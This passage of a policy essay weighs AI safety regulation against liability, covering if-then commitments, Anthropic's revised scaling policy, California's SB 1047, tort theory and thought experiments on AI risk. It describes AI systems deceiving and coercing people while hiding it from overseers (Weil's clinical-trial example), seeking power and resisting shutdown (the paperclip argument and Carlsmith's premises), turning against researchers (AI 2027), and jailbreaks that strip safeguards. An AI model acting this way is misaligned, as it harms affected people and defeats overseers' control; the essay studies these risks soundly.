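The report sums up this approach as "trust but verify". It also uses the history of the internet to respond to the fear that early rules will lock in mistakes. Early engineers designed the network for a small group of trusted users. In 1988 a student's self-copying program compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses it exposed remained after the internet became commercial. A government can therefore also lock in mistakes by doing nothing. The example shows that early choices matter, but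 not that a 1970s legislature would have chosen better security.

In July 2025 the same seventeen academics, joined by three leaders of the California report, took a firmer position. They recommended that policymakers require major AI companies to disclose more about safety, especially to the public. They also warned that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, as with tobacco and fossil fuels. This time they listed their business ties. Unlike Casper's group, they still did not call for a legal duty to test before release, and wanted governments to "incentivize" testing instead. They suggested agreeing in advance on how policy should respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still cooperate.

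### Conditional duties

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this idea for AI in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay development or release if it does not. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

In his main example, the tripwire is a model whose guidance could give someone a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such help from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must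 not release or even keep the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six capabilities that might serve as tripwires.

People can agree on the rule even if they disagree about the forecast. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect the rule to require safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect little more than the cost of testing. Evaluators also know from the rule what to look for, and developers have a reason to prepare safeguards in advance.

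Testing for the tripwire is difficult because researchers can use only harmless stand-ins for the real task. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model and study the conversations to find out where advice matters most. Developers mostly use cheaper tests, such as questions about biology. If a model does badly on easy questions, it probably cannot guide a novice through the whole process, but a good score does not show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests applying safeguards once a model seems to be approaching the tripwire.

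A statute that imposes a conditional duty must still assign the burden of proof. Suppose it required stronger safeguards once a model raised novices' success on a stand-in task by 20 percentage points. Halden, the invented developer from the discussion of SB 1047, ran a small trial and found an increase of 13 points, with a range from about −10 to +37. If the statute used the central estimate, Halden would have no further duty. If the statute instead required Halden to rule out a 20-point increase, the safeguards would apply.

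Karnofsky accepts that these commitments suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run. He wanted outside auditors and regulation, though he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular tripwires.

### Who controls the trigger

A company that sets its own threshold for safeguards can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early example of if-then commitments. It tied capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In it, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

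Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It now commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model only when the company has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. Anthropic also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

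In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) identify a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that became harder to reach. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a strong safety argument at that point.

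Anthropic had changed its triggers before. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently would prompt further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It argued, plausibly, that the main danger came from many people getting past a model's restrictions. But outsiders could not easily tell whether it had changed the standard because the standard was wrong or inconvenient.

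Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had acted slowly, and Anthropic thought some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

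Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and can lead staff to follow the letter of rules they think unreasonable. He also thinks a company that paused alone before it could show the danger was high might seem to be raising a false alarm. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

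Williams and Freund were critical at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment, but later took a more positive view. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that a footnote in the old policy already contained an escape clause for cases where competitors did not take similar precautions. They also see value in the new risk reports. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026.

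A trigger can also be too easy to meet. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that someone might have set in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive, and argues that developers should pause because models have now met or nearly met them all. Hindsight makes it easy to choose triggers that models have since met. A loosely worded trigger would also have required a pause over behaviour that researchers deliberately provoked in a laboratory.

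The rewrite is strong evidence against relying on voluntary commitments, but weaker evidence against conditional duties in law. A company cannot amend a statute by itself, and a legislature has to amend one in public. This protection disappears if the statute lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds, as SB 1047 largely did.

However, putting the trigger in a statute would not make the biology results any clearer. This is a problem for requiring disclosure and testing first, because years of testing may leave legislators unsure whether a model is dangerous. The law could still address that situation by requiring stricter safeguards whenever a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, which is how Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Some harmless models would then have safeguards they did not need.

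## The case for liability after harm instead of enforcement before it

Under rules on testing and disclosure, the state still decides, before anything goes wrong, whether a developer has done enough. The fourth position leaves that decision to the developer and makes it liable if its carelessness leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2024) argued for this in a July 23, 2024 letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, while the legislature was still amending SB 1047. The company offered to support the bill if legislators removed most of its "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a developer over poor precautions before anyone had been hurt.

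### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic thought that models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it. But it objected to enforcement before harm on the grounds that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. Anthropic expected a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models to make mistakes too, and feared that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor practices.

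Under the proposal, a company that spent more than $100 million training a model would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but could decide what to put in it. Before a catastrophe, the state could sue only if the company failed to publish or follow a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the protocol would become evidence. If it fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had carried out the attack.

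Anthropic accepted that a court should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker cannot prevent this. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This contrast is less clear for open models, because users can remove the training. The developer has no more control over a downloaded copy than a laptop maker has over a laptop it has sold, though the developer did choose to release the model in that form.

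Anthropic also hoped to win over honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But other people would bear most of that peril, because a sceptical company that turned out to be wrong could cause thousands of deaths as well as lose its own assets.

In August, legislators dropped the proposed agency, adopted a reasonable care standard, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They also limited most fines to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21 that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain.

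Anthropic still had several objections. The Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for the auditors who would check whether developers had taken reasonable care, and this might bring detailed state standards back indirectly. The Attorney General could still ask a court to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic had also wanted 15 days to report safety incidents instead of the bill's 72 hours, and it thought the whistleblower protections were too broad.

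Anthropic did not want to rely on liability forever. It wrote that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years (August 2026 to August 2027), once the industry had established best practices.

### What the state could have enforced

Under the California Legislature's final text, only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking its safety duties, though employees could have asked a court to protect them from retaliation. Only some of the available remedies required any harm.

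| Remedy | Amount | Available before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on a developer | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations | Only if the violation created an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Fine on an auditor or the operator of a large computing cluster | From $50,000 for an operator's first violation up to $10 million for related violations | Yes |
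| Court order or declaration | None | Yes |
| Damages, including punitive damages | No fixed limit | No, since damages require a loss |

Halden, the invented developer that spent $150 million on computing power, would have faced a fine of at most $15 million for a first violation. This is 3% of the smallest property loss that counted as a critical harm, so Halden would have had more to fear from damages. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, criticised fines based on training cost in an earlier draft of the bill. He argued that a model's training cost is easy to calculate but may be a poor indicator of how much harm it could do.

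The bill would also have stopped developers from using contracts to pass their liability on to customers. It would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

The bill gave people injured by a model no new right to sue, but it preserved their rights under existing law. They could still have sued for negligence, and might have cited a breach of the bill as evidence of carelessness.

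*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings analysis that mostly defends the bill, claims that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. This is wrong. The Attorney General could seek a fine if a violation had caused death, injury or property damage, even if the harm was far less than critical. The Attorney General could also seek a court order before any harm had occurred, so a judge could have told a developer to strengthen a weak protocol or delay a release. Anthropic's August letter correctly described the power to seek these orders.

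### Who would have answered for misuse

In August 2024, Fei-Fei Li published the best-known criticism of the bill's approach to liability, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She wrote that when someone misused a model, the bill would hold both that person and the original developer liable. She thought this unfair because no developer, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", could predict every possible use.

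Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, replied in an open letter that the bill covered only specified catastrophic harms and did not require anyone to predict every use. He said developers would need reasonable safeguards against those harms but would not have to eliminate the risk. He added that a company able to spend $100 million on training was hardly "little tech", and that Li had offered no concrete alternative for dealing with catastrophic risks.

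The bill's final text supports Marcus on most of this. A developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable merely because a criminal used its model. The exclusion for public information would have further protected developers, and the cost thresholds would have exempted almost all of the budding entrepreneurs Li mentioned.

Li was right that the original developer could share liability with the attacker. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* that this applied even if a third party had jailbroken the model by getting around its safeguards. A jailbreak would not have automatically excused the developer, because the bill called for developers to consider the removal of safeguards when they tested a model. But the developer would have been at fault only if it had handled that possibility carelessly.

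Existing negligence law is similar. Someone whose carelessness makes a crime possible can be liable to the victims if the crime was foreseeable, although courts are often cautious about blaming one party for another's deliberate act. Brookings, like Kohler and Klaus, therefore reads the bill as largely clarifying existing law. The blogger thezvi goes further in *Guide to SB 1047*, predicting that a careless developer would "probably" lose badly under existing law after a catastrophe. That is too confident, because no court has tried such a case.

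Brookings also examines other claims about the bill. Critics said that developers would have to prove their models safe in every possible use, but the text at the time explicitly did not require full certainty. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Brookings is less critical of Li's claim that the shutdown requirement would destroy open models, because the wording was ambiguous until the final amendments.

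Developers of open models could have faced liability whether or not SB 1047 became law. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model openly was careless.

### Where the evidence problem returns

Liability appears to avoid the need for evidence about a hypothetical catastrophe. Nobody has to persuade a legislature that a disaster is likely, because the court case begins only after one has happened. The people who know most about the model decide how careful to be. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary can spend nothing on preventing it, and nobody pays damages if no catastrophe occurs.

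But a negligence case also depends on whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm when it released the model. Lawyers would argue over the same evidence that legislators found inconclusive, such as laboratory demonstrations, small trials and expert warnings. A company that had called the risk speculative could argue that the disaster was unforeseeable. Its own test results might disprove this, but only if it had run the tests and kept the records.

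The victims would also have to show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In Halden's trial, 12 of 30 people succeeded with the model's help and 8 of 30 without it. If those rates held for real attackers, about two thirds of the people who succeeded with the model would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in a given successful attack would be only one in three. Plaintiffs in civil cases normally have to show that causation is more likely than not, so the victims would lose on this evidence alone. To win, they would need evidence that the model more than doubled the success rate, or direct evidence such as a record of the attacker's conversations with it.

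Even if the model made the difference, the victims would also have to tie the harm to Halden's carelessness by showing that reasonable safeguards would probably have stopped the attacker. Halden could reply that this attacker was skilled enough to get past any safeguard then in use.

Finally, a jury would have to decide what reasonable care required in a field without settled practices. Jurors who have just heard about thousands of deaths may think the danger was obvious all along, or they may excuse a developer for doing what every other company did. Weil points out that it is extremely hard to prove a safety plan inadequate if nobody had thought of a better one at the time.

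A court would still know more than a legislature does beforehand, since it could examine an actual failure in detail. But the developer has to choose its precautions before the failure, when it faces the same uncertainty as the legislature.

### When the loss is larger than the company

American courts often explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

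Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50 billion loss, and a precaution would remove that risk. The expected loss is $50 billion divided by 10,000, or $5 million, so the developer should take the precaution if it costs less than that. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth up to $2.5 million.

As with the break-even calculation, whether a developer took enough care depends on the probability of the disaster. The same disaster justifies spending $50,000 on precautions if its probability is 1 in a million, and $50 million if it is 1 in 1,000. A jury that cannot tell which probability is closer to the truth cannot decide whether a developer that spent $1 million was careful enough.

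Liability has a second problem, even if everyone knows the probability. A company with $1 billion in assets cannot pay more than $1 billion. Its expected penalty for the $50 billion disaster is therefore $1 billion divided by 10,000, or $100,000. If it cares only about money, it will not spend more than $100,000 on a precaution worth $5 million to the public. If the victims also have only an even chance of proving their case, the expected penalty falls to $50,000.

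Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The problem is smaller for very rich companies, since one with $50 billion in assets would expect to pay the full $5 million. But the problem grows with the size of the disaster. In an essay for Noema, Weil observes that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm makes no difference to its finances. Managers may still care about the victims or their own reputations, but the threat of damages gives them no extra reason to prevent the further harm.

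### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives a general account of when to use liability and when to regulate. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

The best argument for liability is that companies may understand their risks better than a regulator does. If they do, they are better placed to choose precautions, as Anthropic argued. Companies do know more about how a frontier model works and which safeguards it has. Their advantage is smaller in judging how likely an attack is, because that also depends on terrorists' plans, which intelligence agencies probably know more about.

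Developers' limited ability to pay damages favours regulation, as the $50 billion example shows. So does the chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit, because investigators might never learn which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran an open model on their own computer. SB 1047's requirement to make models' actions traceable would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

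Liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike. But this advantage is small when a law covers only a handful of developers.

These conditions mostly favour liability when a harm is easy to trace and amounts to a few million dollars, but they favour some regulation beforehand when the harm is catastrophic, because the two weaknesses of liability are then at their worst. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that either tool can be better than the other, but that using both is generally best. The final version of SB 1047 used both, so it is hard to cite his analysis against the bill.

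### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money.

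He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it struggles to recruit people honestly, it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, giving each another $20 million.

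Present law makes such an award unlikely. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts are also reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensatory damages, and here they would be 200 times as large. State courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but the courts' reluctance comes partly from concern about due process, a constitutional protection that states cannot override by statute.

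The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least has a real failure to study. This is a fair answer to people who want a regulator to set detailed rules. It is a weaker argument against disclosure duties, because a legislature can justify them with a very rough estimate, while a jury's estimate directly determines how much a company pays.

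Near misses may also be too rare. Suppose systems like the one in the example produce a winnable lawsuit only one time in ten. The developer's expected cost from a $2 billion award is then $200 million, but the public's expected loss is still $2 billion. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the company and defeat the purpose.

In some cases there may be no near miss. Weil lists this as a limit of his approach in *The limits of liability* (2024), along with harms whose causes are too indirect for a lawsuit and developers who move to countries with weaker rules. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He proposes higher awards for the kinds of accident whose prevention would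 also make a catastrophe less likely, but the jury would then have another quantity to estimate.

Weil would combine near-miss damages with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and companies have an incentive to invent better precautions. But a court that applied the existing doctrine would first have to find that frontier AI creates a "highly significant risk" even when everyone is careful, which is the point in dispute. A legislature could settle the matter by statute, but it would need its own reasons for thinking the activity so dangerous.

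Critics worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil answers that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But it could also stop some worthwhile projects, because a developer would pay for all of the harm its model causes while collecting only part of the benefit to society. Weil thinks subsidies are a better way to correct this than letting companies impose risks on others for free.

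Weil also wants developers of potentially dangerous models to buy insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's capabilities. Insurance would provide money for victims and make developers pay for risk as soon as they release a model. The requirement would apply before any harm occurred, and a company that could neither find an insurer nor cover the risk itself could not release its model. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. Insurers would have to judge the probability of a catastrophe with no past catastrophes to learn from.

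Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. They suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It limited the liability of nuclear power companies and required them to carry insurance up to that limit. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring catastrophes, because the company no longer bears the full cost of the worst outcomes.

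### Bills to limit or expand liability

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which a state senator introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

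Oddly, the bill would have protected a careless developer whose model killed or seriously injured 100 people, but ordinary negligence law would have applied if the number were 99. Read literally, the bill also required the developer to follow its protocol only until the model's release.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", which was consistent with its 2024 letters. It had wanted courts to use a developer's protocol as evidence of whether the developer had been careful. SB 3444 would instead have let careless companies use the publication of a protocol as part of their defence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University,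 told Munis that a defendant's state of mind is typically irrelevant under the law on highly dangerous activities. Legislators sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, before the Senate had voted on it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record.

Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers. A 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil supported would have made developers liable when their systems harmed people other than the user. The Rhode Island General Assembly explained that developers would not be liable if a user's intentional or negligent behaviour caused the harm. The bill could therefore have applied to a model that acted destructively on its own, but not to a terrorist's deliberate use of one. A new version from February 2026 makes developers liable if the AI's actions would count as negligence or an intentional tort, according to *RI H8052* (2026),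 a summary by the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

A New York bill would go further by making developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using them, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). Victims would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to connect the model to their injuries. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

Two more bills treat AI as a product. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product-liability claims under federal law, according to a law firm's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Illinois's *SB3590* (2026) would allow claims over defective design and inadequate warnings. Such laws work better for injuries to individual users than for catastrophes, because a broader right to damages is worth little if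 the company cannot pay.

Illinois passed a law on frontier AI in July 2026 that relies on published safety plans, audits and incident reports. The Attorney General enforces it, and according to Legal Examiner, a legal news site, it does not give injured people a right to sue.

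## What thought experiments, scenarios and probability estimates can show

Everyone in this dispute has to judge the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened. Legislatures do this when they regulate in advance, insurers when they price a policy, and juries when they decide what a careful developer would have foreseen. Until tests and incidents provide stronger evidence, they have to rely on thought experiments, scenarios, and the probabilities people assign to them.

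### How an imagined case can teach anything

Unlike an ordinary experiment, a thought experiment involves no new observation of nature, so it is puzzling that scientists learn from it. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of physics John Norton answers that thought experiments are arguments in disguise, or "merely picturesque arguments", as he calls them on his website. He argues that pure thought can only rearrange what people already know, so any knowledge of the world in the conclusion must already be in the premises.

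Norton tests theories of thought experiments by whether they can explain pairs that reach opposite results. Suppose a helicopter rotor pushes a mass m of air downwards each second at speed v, which gives a lift of mv. If you double the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If you also halve its rate of turning, it moves 2m of air each second at speed v/2, so the lift is still mv. If you repeat this forever, you arrive at an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. But a motionless rotor of any finite size produces no lift, so if you start with one and keep doubling its radius, you arrive at an infinitely large motionless rotor with no lift. On Norton's view, at least one of the arguments must contain a false premise or a bad step. The suspect step here is the assumption that whatever is true at every stage of an endless series is also true at its limit. Arguments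 that extrapolate from slightly smarter AI systems to unlimited intelligence deserve the same suspicion.

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, thinks a few thought experiments do more than this. His best example is Galileo's reply to Aristotle, who held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. If Aristotle were right, a musket ball and a cannonball tied together should fall faster than the cannonball alone, because the pair is heavier. But the lighter ball should also hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed. Galileo used no new data, and his conclusion is not a truth of logic, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Brown infers that Galileo perceived a law of nature with the mind's eye. He allows that such perception can go wrong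 and accepts that the burden of proof is on him.

Brown himself mentions that if you drop the two balls, the cannonball lands first. Galileo's result holds in a vacuum. Anyone who writes out Galileo's reasoning as an argument, as Norton recommends, soon notices the missing premise that nothing else, such as air, affects the fall.

A legislature can use Norton's method of restating a thought experiment as an argument with explicit premises without deciding whether he or Brown is right about Galileo's thought experiment. Even Brown claims special insight for only a small number of thought experiments, all about laws of nature. The goals of a future commercial product depend instead on how somebody builds it. Stating the premises also lets a developer dispute them at a hearing, which it could hardly do if a senator relied on intuition.

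### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known thought experiment about AI in 2003. In it, an extremely capable system has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system does not hate people, but they might switch it off, and they occupy land and use materials that could become paperclips. It eventually converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclips and the factories that make them.

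Bostrom's example depends on two more general claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. With the premises written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

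1. The system pursues its goal over a long period, and more progress always counts as better.
2. It plans with an accurate model of the world, including what people might do to it.
3. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference would help it reach the goal.
4. It is able to get these things despite human resistance.
5. Nothing else in its goals or circumstances outweighs the advantage of getting them.
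6. Therefore it will seek resources and resist shutdown, even at people's expense.

The most secure premise in the paperclip thought experiment is that resources and continued operation help a machine achieve its goal, since they help with almost any large project, from making paperclips to curing cancer. The other premises are about a particular machine, and the thought experiment cannot show that anyone has built such a machine or will build one.

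The argument does establish a possibility. According to the philosopher R. V. Cooper, someone who can develop an imagined situation into a consistent model may conclude that it is possible. Nobody has found a contradiction in the paperclip story, but it is just as easy to imagine a system that makes a thousand paperclips and stops. Bostrom's reply to a similar suggestion was that a system with a fixed target might keep using resources to check its count. Whether a real system would do that depends on how its developers trained it to handle doubt, so judging his reply also requires facts about real systems.

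The orthogonality thesis has the same limit, because it is only about what is possible in principle. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, accepts that a machine programmed to lose at chess will not discover, as it gets smarter, that it ought to win. But he points out that intelligence and goals could still be strongly linked in practice.

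The dispute over whether AI systems would seek power is about which goals training produces, and counting possible goals can't settle it. People who find the argument alarming often add that most possible goals would reward a system for seeking power. Even if that is true, developers don't draw goals at random. They train models on human writing and reward behaviour they find useful, which may favour goals close to those they intended. A system that books a flight and then stops also has little reason to seek power. But developers don't choose goals precisely either. Carlsmith describes current methods as a search for systems that score well on measured behaviour, while nobody directly controls or understands their objectives.

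Carlsmith is similarly careful about a popular comparison with apes, which he calls suggestive but "far from airtight". The argument is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so they should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. But chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the systems they build.

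A regulator can use the premises as a list of things to test, such as whether a given model makes long-range plans or interferes when someone tries to switch it off. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the precondition that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The argument can therefore support a duty to test for these properties, but not by itself a ban on releasing a given model, because a ban requires the premises to be true of that model. Laboratory researchers have since produced evidence on several of the premises. The argument has little bearing on terrorists' use of a model, which was Wiener's main concern, because the terrorist supplies the goal.

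### What the nuclear comparison needs

Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with a nuclear weapon, whose harm people could predict before any had exploded. Norton would call that prediction an argument with excellent premises, because physicists had already measured how uranium splits and how much energy it releases, and people knew what explosions do to cities.

Even so, the prediction was reliable only about the kind of harm. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which its designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers had a sound theory and knew the stakes, but their estimate was still too low by a factor of about two to four.

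AI researchers have much less theory to work with. They have found that a model's average error in predicting text varies regularly with the computing power used to train it, but they cannot use this to predict which dangerous skills a model will acquire, let alone what goals it will have.

The comparison works for part of the problem. If someone released a pathogen that spreads easily and kills a tenth of the people it infects, epidemiologists could roughly estimate the deaths before they occurred, but not how much a chatbot had raised the chance of the release. For weapons, a legislature can therefore treat the scale of the harm as well established and ask for evidence on the model's contribution. For loss of control, there is no theory to rely on at almost every step.

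### Scenarios and the pull of detail

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to an event can make it seem more likely, even though it can't make it more probable. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and gave a higher figure because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

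*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the most widely discussed scenario this detailed. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models. In 2027 the company's researchers find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company carries on and AI systems later kill almost everyone, while in the other it slows down and people keep control.

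If a scenario like this needs ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Requiring them to happen on exact dates lowers it further. The co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the events, but their median estimates were later, so they did not claim that the events would probably happen by then.

A disaster can be much more probable than any single scenario that leads to it. Suppose five scenarios, at most one of which can happen, lead to the same disaster, and each has a 3% chance. The disaster then has a 15% chance, and ruling out one scenario removes only three percentage points.

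A scenario's ending depends on some details more than others. In *AI 2027*, the theft by China makes the race more intense, but a rival American company could have the same effect. The ending depends much more on the claim that AI systems can take over AI research and greatly speed it up. If that claim is wrong, most other stories about a sudden loss of control in the next few years also become less likely, so critics learn more by examining it than by doubting the theft.

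A scenario can also expose gaps in a law, and for that it only has to be plausible. In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its most capable systems internally before the public can use them, so a duty that began at public release would come too late. The final text of SB 1047 covered most internal use and would have applied in this case. Such a scenario helps legislators draft a duty, but they need other evidence to decide whether the duty is worth imposing. They should also remember that people who write long scenarios usually choose to write about disasters.

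### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that people have lost control of will permanently destroy humanity's potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He broke the scenario into steps and gave each one a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

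| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to use, are much easier to build than ones that do not | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in use and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
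| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

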